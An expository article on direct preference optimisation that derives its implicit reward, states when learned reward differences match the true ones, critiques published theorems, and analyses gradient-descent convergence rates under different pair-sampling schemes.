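# Convergence of DPO's learned reward differences to the true ones

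## The reward implied by a DPO-trained policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which a rater preferred to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO doesn't fit a scoring model, but the language model it trains implies a score for every answer, which can be computed from the model's probabilities. Under suitable assumptions, these implied scores match the ones behind the preferences, up to a constant for each prompt. A falling training loss doesn't guarantee that they match in a given training run.

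DPO's appeal is largely practical. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts four models in memory for RLHF and two for DPO. In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, GPT-4 acting as judge preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. These win rates measure the answers a model produces, not whether its implied rewards are correct.

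### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. In the standard pipeline the model generates two answers to each prompt and a person picks one. Labels of this sort vary: two people who read the same pair may disagree. A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 accounts for the variation by giving every answer a score, the true reward $r(x,y)$, and letting the difference between two scores set the odds:

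$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so a rater picks the first answer with probability 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, 0.731 when the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and 0.953 when it is higher by 3. The reward difference is the log-odds of that choice. Nobody observes the true reward, and the assumption is only that labels behave as if it existed.

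### From a reward to a policy and back

Suppose for a moment that the reward were known. RLHF would then look for the policy (the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed model, normally the one training starts from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the log of the ratio of $\pi$'s probability to the reference policy's, averaged over answers drawn from $\pi$. Beta sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards text on which a learned reward is unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

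This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In terms of $\pi^{*}$, the objective for a single prompt is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$. The optimal policy is thus the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling factor is hard to compute in practice because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer.

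Rafailov and colleagues took the logarithm of this formula and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It makes sense for any policy $\pi$, optimal or not, provided that the reference policy gives every answer some probability; write it $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log [\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. The second term is the same for all answers to a prompt. Subtract the rewards of two such answers and it cancels, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing beyond that subtraction. The probability of a label therefore depends on the policy and the reference policy alone, and ordinary maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

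$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

A gradient step on this loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. The original paper used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

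### Why only differences count

For two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, the difference error is the true reward difference minus the implicit one:

$$\delta(y,y') = \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] - \big[\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y')\big].$$

In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) studied how fast gradient descent drives this quantity to zero for every pair. A positive value means the policy implies too small an advantage for $y$.

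An error defined on the rewards of single answers would be a poor target. Adding a constant to the true rewards of all answers to one prompt leaves every reward difference, and therefore every label probability, unchanged, so no number of preference labels on that prompt can identify the constant. The constant doesn't affect the optimal policy under the penalised objective either, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$ and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts and add that each family of rewards differing only by such constants has exactly one member that a policy can represent as an implicit reward. For that member $Z(x)$ equals 1, so the level of an implicit reward is in this sense set by the requirement that probabilities sum to one.

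The constant also differs between prompts, so a DPO-trained policy used as a scoring model can misrank answers to different prompts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example in which the prompts are a low-mileage engine and a high-mileage engine, and the answers are to keep the engine or replace it. Keeping the low-mileage engine has a true reward of 1.0, and keeping the high-mileage one has a true reward of 0.2. With a beta of 0.5, the optimal policy's implicit rewards for these two choices are 0.239 and 0.301, which reverses their order. For each engine, the implicit reward difference between keeping and replacing still equals the true difference.

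### Three answers worked through

In a simple example, one prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 1/3 and 0. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, and beta is 1. Shi and colleagues use the same rewards and reference policy to prove a limit on the speed of DPO. The exponentials of the rewards are 2.718, 1.396 and 1, which sum to 5.114. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the optimal policy.

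| Answer | True reward | Optimal probability | Implicit reward | True minus implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.532 | 0.467 | 0.533 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.273 | −0.200 | 0.533 |
| C | 0.000 | 0.196 | −0.533 | 0.533 |

A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 0.667 and C's by 1, and B's exceeds C's by 0.333. These differences equal the true ones, but each implicit reward is lower than the true reward by 0.533, the logarithm of $Z$. B therefore has a positive true reward and a negative implicit one. This is not an error, because the sign of an implicit reward shows only whether the policy gives the answer more or less probability than the reference policy does.

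If beta is lowered to 0.1, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.9987. The implicit rewards become 0.110, −0.557 and −0.890, but the differences between them stay the same. Two very different policies can therefore imply the same reward differences when each policy's rewards are computed with its own beta.

### Four meanings of "DPO converges"

People who report that a DPO run has converged usually mean that the loss has stopped falling. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit differences are zero and the loss per comparison is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose that raters compare the three pairs in the example equally often and that labels are unlimited. Training then minimises the population loss, which averages the DPO loss over the true label probabilities. This loss cannot fall below 0.634, because the labels are partly random. A policy that gives A, B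 and C probabilities of 0.430, 0.308 and 0.261 has a loss of 0.648. This is about three quarters of the way from the starting loss to the minimum, but each implicit difference is still only half the true one. Near its minimum, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the implicit differences, so the last part of that error barely shows on a training curve.

A stricter reading is that the differences have the right signs, so that the better answer has a higher implicit reward than the worse one. The policy with halved differences passes this test on all three pairs. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out that this test is easy to confuse with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Ranking accuracy depends on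 the log-probability margin, the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, which does not include beta or the reference policy. They show that at a perfect optimum, this ratio equals the reference policy's ratio times the odds of the label raised to the power 1/beta. If the reference policy had made B ten times as probable as A, the optimal policy with beta at 1 would still make B about five times as probable, although the implicit difference between them would be exactly right. So the ranking accuracies below 60% that Chen and colleagues measured in open preference-tuned models do not by themselves show that the implicit differences were wrong. However, they estimated that perfect training from the same reference policies would have achieved accuracies 19 to 59 percentage points higher, so the reference policies do not fully explain the low accuracies.

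A still stricter requirement is that the sizes of the differences are right, meaning that the difference error goes to zero. Sizes matter whenever someone uses the implicit reward to measure how much better one answer is than another. They also matter for the policy, because an error of $\delta$ multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ relative to the optimum. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.1 makes that ratio wrong by a factor of 2.7.

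Finally, convergence can mean that the policy is optimal for the penalised objective. This follows if the differences are right for every pair of answers to a prompt, because the differences fix the probabilities up to a common factor, and the probabilities must sum to one. An optimal policy can still give the worst answer substantial probability, which is 0.196 in the example with beta at 1. If the differences are right for only some pairs, the policy can be far from optimal. For example, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.066, 0.034 and 0.900 has the correct difference between A and B, but C is the worst answer. Training can also shift probability towards bad answers in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to others, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark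 dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had reduced the loss, but probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

A policy can also perform almost optimally with wrong reward differences. With beta at 0.1, B and C together have a probability of 0.13%. Raising C's implicit reward by 0.3 nearly eliminates the gap between B and C but lowers the policy's average true reward by less than 0.001. Good answers are therefore weak evidence about the implicit rewards of answers that the policy rarely gives.

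### What has to hold

With unlimited labels on every pair and no restriction on the policy, minimizing the DPO loss recovers the true reward differences exactly. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states this as a lemma. Real training departs from these conditions in several ways, and any one of them can make the learned differences deviate from the true ones.

One reason the learned reward differences can differ from the true ones is that training may stop before it reaches the minimum the lemma describes. A run takes a finite number of gradient steps from the reference policy, and its speed depends on the step size and on which pairs it draws.

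Convergence also requires variation in the labels. A finite reward difference implies that the worse answer sometimes wins, and how often it wins determines the size of the difference. If the better answer wins 73 times in 100, the estimated difference is about 1, but if it wins all 100, there is no finite estimate. Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets either have a single rater or publish only aggregated labels, so this proportion is often missing.

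The amount and coverage of the data also matter. With only a few labels, the estimate of the odds is noisy, and if no chain of comparisons links an answer to the rest, its odds against them can't be estimated. Rawat therefore argues that DPO can identify reward differences only on the comparisons that the data cover.

The implicit reward also depends on which distributions the policy can represent. The three-answer example uses a tabular policy, which has a free parameter for every answer and can represent any distribution. A language model shares its parameters across all prompts and answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) treats the implicit rewards that such a policy can produce as a strict subset of all reward functions. The true reward may lie outside this subset, whatever constant is added to it for each prompt.

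The remaining condition is that raters' choice probabilities are a logistic function of the true reward differences. The DPO loss assumes this when it converts label odds into reward differences, so if raters' choices follow another rule, a perfect fit to the odds gives the wrong differences. If preferences are circular, with A usually beating B, B usually beating C and C usually beating A, no rewards for the three answers can reproduce them.

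## Unlimited data, every pair compared, any policy allowed

DPO recovers the true reward differences when it has unlimited labels on every pair and a tabular policy. The proof is short and uses each assumption at a particular step, so it also shows what goes wrong when an assumption fails.

### Why the differences agree

Take two answers to one prompt. Write $a$ for their true reward difference and $b$ for their implicit one, so that the difference error $\delta$ is $a - b$. Raters prefer the first answer with probability $\sigma(a)$, while the policy predicts $\sigma(b)$. Over many labels, the average loss on this pair is

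$$\ell(a,b) = -\sigma(a)\log\sigma(b) - \sigma(-a)\log\sigma(-b).$$

The first term comes from raters who chose the first answer and the second from raters who chose the other. The population loss sums these expressions over pairs, weighting each pair by how often the sampler (the rule that picks pairs for labelling) draws it.

Each expression is a cross-entropy between the true and the predicted label probabilities. A cross-entropy equals the entropy of the true label, which the policy cannot change, plus the KL divergence between the two probabilities. That divergence is zero when the probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Because the logistic function is strictly increasing, the probabilities agree only when the learned and true reward differences are equal. The loss on a pair is therefore at its minimum exactly when the difference error is zero.

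A policy that minimises the term for every pair also minimises the whole sum. The optimal policy of the penalised objective does this, because its implicit reward differences equal the true ones for every pair. It is the only policy that does, because the full set of differences determines the policy's probabilities.

The Bradley–Terry model supplies $\sigma(a)$ and guarantees that the log-odds of different pairs are consistent, so that one set of rewards fits them all. The tabular assumption lets training reach the optimal policy, whereas a restricted policy may have to accept an error on one pair to reduce the error on another. The reference policy must give every answer some probability, because the log-ratio is otherwise undefined. Label probabilities must lie strictly between 0 and 1. If raters always chose the same answer in a pair, the loss would keep falling as $b$ grew and would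 have no minimum. Finite true rewards prevent this when labels are unlimited, but a small sample can easily contain pairs whose labels all agree.

A suitable policy always exists because every class of rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt includes one that a policy can represent. Rafailov and colleagues proved this under mild assumptions. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class gives the representable one. Rewards written in terms of a policy can therefore express any pattern of Bradley–Terry preferences. The theorem also covers the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several answers.

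### Comparisons that form a connected graph

Raters do not need to compare every pair. For each prompt, the comparisons form a graph, with a point for each answer and a line between any two answers that raters compare. If the graph is connected, the difference between any two answers is the sum of the differences along a path between them. In the three-answer example, comparing A with B and B with C gives differences of 0.667 and 0.333, so the difference between A and C must be 1, although nobody has compared them. For $n$ answers, $n-1$ pairs are enough if they connect all the answers.

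Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, impose the same condition to derive a correct policy from correct differences on the compared pairs. They also require the graph's diameter, the largest number of comparisons needed to link two answers, to be finite. The diameter matters when learning is imperfect, because errors also add along a path. If every compared pair has an error of at most 0.1, the learned difference between two answers five comparisons apart can be off by as much as 0.5.

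Comparisons don't determine the reward difference between answers in unconnected groups. Suppose raters compare A with B and never see C. A policy can then give C any probability strictly between 0 and 1 and divide the rest between A and B in the proportion 0.661 to 0.339. All these policies have the same loss. The policy a training run reaches depends on its starting point and optimiser. In general, if a prompt's answers form $g$ unconnected groups, $g-1$ reward differences remain undetermined.

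Yang and colleagues expect datasets with reasonable coverage of answers to satisfy the condition. This is plausible for a short list of candidate answers. But some public datasets have only two answers and one label for each prompt, as Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. The graph for such a prompt has a single line joining the two answers, and every other answer a language model could produce lies outside the graph.

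### How much error a small excess loss can hide

The proof describes a policy exactly at the minimum. For a policy near it, the relevant quantity is the excess loss on a pair, which is what remains after subtracting the entropy:

$$\ell(a,b) - \ell(a,a) = \sigma(a)\log\frac{\sigma(a)}{\sigma(b)} + \sigma(-a)\log\frac{\sigma(-a)}{\sigma(-b)}.$$

This is the KL divergence between two biased coin flips, one with the true label probability and one with the predicted probability. The same error in the reward difference can produce very different KL divergences, depending on the size of the true difference. In each row below, the implicit difference is too large by 2.

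| True difference | Implicit difference | True label probability | Predicted label probability | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5000 | 0.8808 | 0.4338 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8808 | 0.9820 | 0.1296 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.9820 | 0.9975 | 0.0203 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.9975 | 0.9997 | 0.0028 |

The error raises the loss about 155 times as much in the first row as in the last. When the true difference is 6, raters choose the worse answer about 25 times in 10,000, while the policy in the last row predicts about 3 in 10,000. The loss depends on these probabilities, which are almost equal, so the error adds little. An implicit difference of 4, which is too small by 2, would raise the loss more, by about 0.0107.

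A general bound follows from the shape of the loss. As a function of $b$, the loss on a pair has zero slope at $b = a$, and its second derivative is the slope of the logistic function, $\sigma'(b) = \sigma(b)\sigma(-b)$. Taylor's theorem then gives

$$\ell(a,b) - \ell(a,a) \;\ge\; \frac{m}{2}\,\delta^2,$$

where $m$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function between $a$ and $b$. The slope is 0.25 at zero, 0.105 at 2 and 0.0003 at 8. If both differences lie between −2 and 2, an excess loss of 0.001 therefore limits the error to 0.14. If they can be as large as 8, the same excess loss only rules out errors above 2.4.

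The training loss is also an average over pairs, so a pair that makes up one thousandth of the comparisons adds only one thousandth of its excess loss to the total. The learned reward difference for a rarely compared pair can therefore be far from the true one with little effect on the total loss, even when the true difference is small.

Yang and colleagues use a bound of this kind to argue that training diagnostics alone can show how close a policy is to the best available one. Their bound says that the root-mean-square error is at most proportional to the square root of the loss gap divided by the smallest slope, however many pairs there are. It assumes only that this slope is positive, which is true for any finite set of differences, but it is loose when some of the differences are large. Applying the method to the population loss also requires knowing the gap. The minimum loss is the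 average entropy of the labels, which depends on the unknown label probabilities, so an observed loss of 0.64 might be close to the minimum or far above it.

### Correct rewards and the order of answers

A policy that recovers the rewards exactly can still make a worse answer more probable than a better one. The optimal policy ranks answers by $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + r/\beta$, which follows from the formula Chen and colleagues derived for the ratio of two answers' probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives the worse of two answers a probability of 0.9 and the better one 0.1. The better answer becomes more probable only if its reward is higher by more than $\beta \log 9$, or about $2.2\beta$. Raters would have to choose it more than 90% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, but 55.5% is enough if $\beta$ is 0.1. Below the threshold, the optimal policy correctly gives the better answer a higher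 implicit reward but a lower probability.

### The claim that DPO and RLHF are only conditionally equivalent

Yang and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the same formula. Their central theorem is that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the optimal policy prefers the better answer in every labelled pair. This requires the reference policy's log-probability margin to exceed minus the reward difference divided by beta, the threshold just described. They argue that if any pair fails this condition, RLHF stops at the optimal policy while DPO continues past it.

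The two-answer example tests this claim directly. With beta and the true reward difference both set to 1, raters choose the better answer 73.1% of the time. The condition fails because the reward difference is below 2.2. The optimal policy raises the better answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.232, which gives an implicit reward difference of exactly 1 and a population loss of 0.582, the lowest possible. Raising that probability further, to 0.5, increases the implicit difference to 2.2 and the loss to 0.696, slightly above the untrained policy's 0.693. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same optimum in this example, although the theorem implies that they cannot.

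The error is in the second half of the proof, which counts only the labels that favour the better answer. Yang and colleagues move a little probability from the worse answer to the better one and show that the loss on those labels falls, as it does in the example, from 0.313 to 0.105. But 26.9% of the labels favour the worse answer, and the loss on these rises from 1.313 to 2.303, so the overall loss rises. The calculation also never uses the assumption that the condition fails. It would therefore apply equally to a pair that met the condition, which would contradict the first half of the theorem.

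In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution behind DPO "holds regardless of the sign" of the optimal policy's log-probability margin. They defend the theorem by arguing that the loss on a labelled pair always falls as this margin grows. This is true for a single label, and for a dataset in which no pair is labelled both ways. In those cases no finite margin minimises the loss, whether or not the reference policy meets their condition.

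They also define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that still favour the worse answer, though less than the reference policy does, and they warn that weak gradients can trap DPO there. In the example, the optimal policy belongs to this set, because its log-probability margin of −1.2 lies between the reference policy's −2.2 and zero. A DPO run that stops at this policy has therefore reached the optimum of its objective. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF produces such policies too, as the best trade-off between reward and the penalty.

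Their measurements are better evidence of a weakness in the objective that DPO and RLHF share. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and beta at 0.1, 45.5% of the pairs in a preference dataset failed the condition. The reference policy's log-probability margins had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the reward term meant to correct them averaged 0.20. The percentage depends on the scale of the rewards. An average of 0.20 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, at which raters would choose the better answer only 50.5% of the time, and real raters may well agree more often. But even a reward difference of 1 would add only 10 to the margin, which is small compared with a standard deviation of almost 47.

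Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO) to correct the order of answers. CPO subtracts a positive amount from the implicit reward difference inside the loss. They derive that the implicit difference at the optimum then exceeds the true one by that amount, so CPO strengthens the preference for the labelled winners but does not learn the correct reward differences.

This trade can improve the answers, especially when the reference policy is bad. One experiment trained the reference policy on the rejected answers from 20% of the data, then ran DPO and CPO on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers to user requests, the length-adjusted win rate was 17.2% for DPO and 27.6% for CPO. With the ordinary reference policy and a different judge, the rates were 25.1% and 26.6%.

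### Which policy the labels should produce

Hu and colleagues object to DPO's optimum on other grounds. They prefer a policy whose own probabilities reproduce the odds of the labels:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x) + \pi(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, such a policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. DPO's optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The two are the same if the reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$, as in the three-answer example, but in general they differ.

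DPO can therefore make a policy worse on prompts where the reference policy was already good. Hu and colleagues consider a reference policy that matches the target on some prompts and is poor on others. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if minimising the DPO loss improves the policy on the prompts where the reference is poor, it must move the policy away from the target on the others. The result covers a wide family of losses that compare the policy with the reference policy in the same way on every prompt.

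The formula for DPO's optimum shows that if the reference policy already reflects the preferences, DPO applies them a second time. Suppose the target probabilities of three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reference policy equals the target. With beta at 1, the optimal policy is proportional to the squares of these numbers, which gives 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022. The implicit reward difference between the first two answers is still $\log 2$, as it should be, so the objection applies to the policy and not to the identification of rewards.

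Hu and colleagues also object to how DPO's optimum changes with beta. At very large values, it approaches the reference policy, as one would want. At very small values, they would like it to approach the target, but it puts all its probability on the best answer. They confirmed this with the same three target probabilities and a beta of 0.00001. DPO converged to the first answer alone, while their method, explicit preference optimisation (EXPO), converged to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

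In one version of EXPO, the loss on labelled pairs is $\log[1 + \pi(y_l \mid x)/\pi(y_w \mid x)]$, which is the DPO loss with beta set to 1 and the reference policy removed. The cross-entropy proof applies directly, with the log-probability margin in place of the implicit reward difference. A second term pulls the policy towards the reference policy. If the reference policy equals the target, the same policy minimises both terms, and training does not change the policy.

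Whether DPO's behaviour is a defect depends on what the model is for. Hu and colleagues value the diversity of their target, but a model that matched it would give the worst of these three answers a tenth of the time. Someone who wants the best answer as often as possible would prefer DPO's limit.

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about DPO by making a different assumption about the target. It assumes that the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model with rewards $\beta \log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi^{*}$ is the policy that training should produce. The labels then describe the change from the reference policy to the target, which the paper calls differential information. The paper proves that, under this assumption, fitting the labels recovers the target if and only if the reward has DPO's log-ratio form, up to a constant.

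This result depends mostly on its assumption, which amounts to saying that the target is the optimal policy for the true reward. The identification proof already shows that DPO finds that policy. Won and colleagues note that if the labels reflected the target directly, with rewards of $\beta \log \pi^{*}$, the right form would be $\beta \log \pi$. Hu and colleagues have this case in mind, with $\beta = 1$. The two papers therefore do not contradict each other, because the log-ratio is uniquely right for only one of the two targets.

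Won and colleagues also describe a way of building data that meets their assumption. Preferred answers come from the reference policy and rejected ones from a second policy, $\pi_l$. If the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and $\pi_l$ gives them 0.2 and 0.8, then A is preferred in 80% of the pairs that contain both answers, because $0.5 \times 0.8$ is four times $0.5 \times 0.2$. The labels therefore follow a Bradley–Terry model with the reward $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_l)$, regardless of what a rater would think of the answers. With beta at 1, DPO's optimum gives A a probability of 0.8.

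Every choice of second policy leads to some optimum in this way. Won and colleagues show that for this optimum to be the intended target, the second policy should be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi^{*})^{\beta}$. They built synthetic data that met this condition, for policies with one free parameter per answer, and DPO came closer to the target than four competing losses did. The experiment satisfied the conditions of the identification proof by construction, so it checks the proof numerically but doesn't show how closely ordinary preference data, in which raters choose the winners, meet the condition on the second policy. They report that the preferences in real instruction-following datasets fit the differential-information reading better than the direct one.

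## Gradient descent on a small set of answers

The identification proof locates the minimum of the population loss, but training only approaches that minimum step by step. Shi and colleagues studied how quickly the difference error goes to zero during gradient descent. If every pair of answers gets equal weight, each step shrinks the error by a roughly constant factor. Convergence is much faster if pairs with larger reward differences get somewhat more weight, because each step then roughly squares the error.

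The setting is a single prompt with $n$ possible answers. The policy is a tabular softmax: each answer $y$ has its own parameter $\theta_y$ and a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, training starts at the reference policy, and the step size $\eta$ is $1/(\beta^2 n)$. Each step uses the exact gradient of the population loss, so at first there is no noise. The argument extends easily to many prompts.

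Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 is restrictive. Two rewards can then differ by at most 1, so raters choose the better answer at most 73.1% of the time.

### How one step changes the difference error

With a tabular softmax, implicit reward differences are linear in the parameters:

$$\hat r(y) - \hat r(y') = \beta\big[(\theta_y - \theta_{y'}) - (\theta^{\mathrm{ref}}_y - \theta^{\mathrm{ref}}_{y'})\big].$$

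Take a pair with true difference $a$ and implicit difference $b$. The derivative of its loss with respect to $b$ is $\sigma(b) - \sigma(a)$, so gradient descent raises $b$ when the policy predicts too few wins for the first answer and lowers it when the policy predicts too many. Write $\Delta(y,y') = \sigma(a) - \sigma(b)$ for this gap between the true and predicted label probabilities, and $w(y,y')$ for the weight that the sampler gives the pair. One step adds $\eta\beta \sum_{y''} w(y,y'')\,\Delta(y,y'')$ to $\theta_y$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives the change in the implicit reward of $y$, and subtracting the corresponding change for $y'$ gives the update of the difference error:

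$$\delta_{t+1}(y,y') = \delta_t(y,y') - \eta\beta^2 \sum_{y''} \big[ w(y,y'')\,\Delta_t(y,y'') - w(y',y'')\,\Delta_t(y',y'') \big].$$

The main text of the paper prints $\beta$ where this formula has $\beta^2$, but the proofs in its appendix use the correct power.

The sum runs over all the answers because each parameter affects every comparison that includes its answer. The error on one pair therefore depends on how well the policy fits the others. With the step size above, $\eta\beta^2$ equals $1/n$, so the update does not depend on beta. Two runs with different betas then have the same difference errors at every step, although their policies differ.

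Shi and colleagues scale the loss so that different samplers can share one step size. Under uniform sampling, this gives every pair a weight of 4, the reciprocal of the logistic function's slope at zero, so $4\Delta$ is close to $\delta$ when all the differences are small. For each third answer $y''$, the errors satisfy $\delta(y,y'') - \delta(y',y'') = \delta(y,y')$, so the sum is about $n\,\delta(y,y')$ and the step removes nearly all of the error. Training would finish in one step if the logistic function were a straight line with slope 1/4, so the remaining error comes from the function's curvature.

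In the three-answer example, one step of uniform sampling produces implicit differences of 0.941 between A and C, 0.627 between A and B, and 0.314 between B and C. The true values are 1, 0.667 and 0.333, so the largest error falls from 1 to 0.059.

### A constant factor per step under uniform sampling

For uniform sampling, Shi and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps

$$|\delta(y,y')| \le 0.588^T \quad \text{for every pair.}$$

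The number 0.588 comes from $m$, the smallest slope of the logistic function that can occur during training. By the mean value theorem, $\Delta$ equals $\delta$ times the slope at some point between the implicit and true differences. This slope is at most 1/4, so a correction based on a slope of 1/4 leaves at most a fraction $1 - 4m$ of a pair's own error. Slopes also differ between the comparisons with third answers, and the proof allows these differences to add an error of up to the same fraction of the largest error on any pair. The new largest error is therefore at most $2 - 8m$ times the old one.

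To find $m$, the proof first bounds the implicit differences. After the first step, the error is at most $1 - 4\sigma'(1)$, or 0.214. Since true differences are at most 1, implicit differences are at most 1.214, where the slope of $\sigma$ is about 0.1766. This gives a factor of $2 - 8 \times 0.1766$, which is just under 0.588. Later errors are smaller, so the implicit differences stay in this range. The proof establishes the slightly stronger bound $0.214 \times 0.588^{T-1}$.

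The allowance for third answers is larger than necessary. If the answers are ordered by the error in their implicit rewards (true minus implicit), then any pair's own error plus the gaps between that pair and the two ends of the ordering equals the largest error on any pair. Since the contributions of third answers are at most $1 - 4m$ times these gaps, the total is at most $1 - 4m$ times the largest error. The same inequalities therefore support a factor of about 0.294 instead of 0.588.

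### Why uniform sampling cannot do better than linear

Convergence is called linear when the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step, because the number of correct digits then grows in proportion to the number of steps. Shi and colleagues use the three-answer example to show that uniform sampling can't improve on this. For any beta and any fixed step size up to $2/(\beta^2 n)$, they start from a policy that is close to the optimum but still has some error on every pair. They prove that the largest error after $T$ steps is at least $\gamma^T$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant that depends on the starting policy.

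Near the optimum, $\Delta$ is approximately $\sigma'(a)\,\delta$, where $a$ is the true difference. The slope $\sigma'(a)$ is 0.197 for A and C, 0.224 for A and B, and 0.243 for B and C. The ideal step size for a pair would be the reciprocal of its slope, but the slopes differ, so no single step size is ideal for every pair. Only two of the three errors are independent, because the error between A and C is the sum of the other two. Each step multiplies the vector of two independent errors by a two-by-two matrix, and an error vector can disappear faster than linearly only if the matrix sends it to zero.

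At the standard step size, the matrix has eigenvalues of 0.169 and 0.061, so in the long run each step leaves about 17% of the error. The best fixed step size for this example, about 1.13 times the standard one, reduces this to about 6%.

The lower bound applies to runs that start near the optimum, whereas the upper bound applies to runs that start from the reference policy. But in the example, a run from the reference policy soon behaves like one that started near the optimum. Its largest error is 0.059 after one step and 0.0095, 0.0016 and 0.00027 after the next three, falling to about a sixth of its previous value each time.

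### Weighting pairs by the inverse of the slope

Uniform sampling corrects pairs with large reward differences too weakly, because the loss is flatter there. The remedy is to give each pair a weight equal to the inverse of its slope. The logistic function has a convenient identity for this:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(x)} = (1+e^{x})(1+e^{-x}) = 2 + e^{x} + e^{-x}.$$

If each pair has weight $w = 1/\sigma'(a)$, a Taylor expansion around the true difference gives $w\Delta = \delta$ plus a term of order $\delta^2$. In the update, the linear parts sum over third answers to exactly $n\,\delta(y,y')$, so a step size of $1/(\beta^2 n)$ cancels the old error and leaves only squared errors.

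The identity also shows how to draw the pairs. The constant 2 corresponds to pairs in which both answers are drawn uniformly. The exponential terms correspond to pairs in which one answer is drawn with probability proportional to $e^{r}$ and the other with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$, which tends to pair a high-reward answer with a low-reward one. Shi and colleagues mix the two kinds of pair in the proportion the identity requires. In the three-answer example, this reward-guided sampler gives A and C a weight of 5.09, A and B 4.46, and B and C 4.11, while uniform sampling gives each pair 4.

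The reward-guided sampler needs the true rewards, which training is supposed to find. The policy-guided sampler replaces them with the current implicit rewards. Its analysis expands $\Delta$ around the implicit difference instead of the true one, and the linear term cancels in the same way. The sampler has to be updated as the policy changes, so it needs labels on new pairs throughout training.

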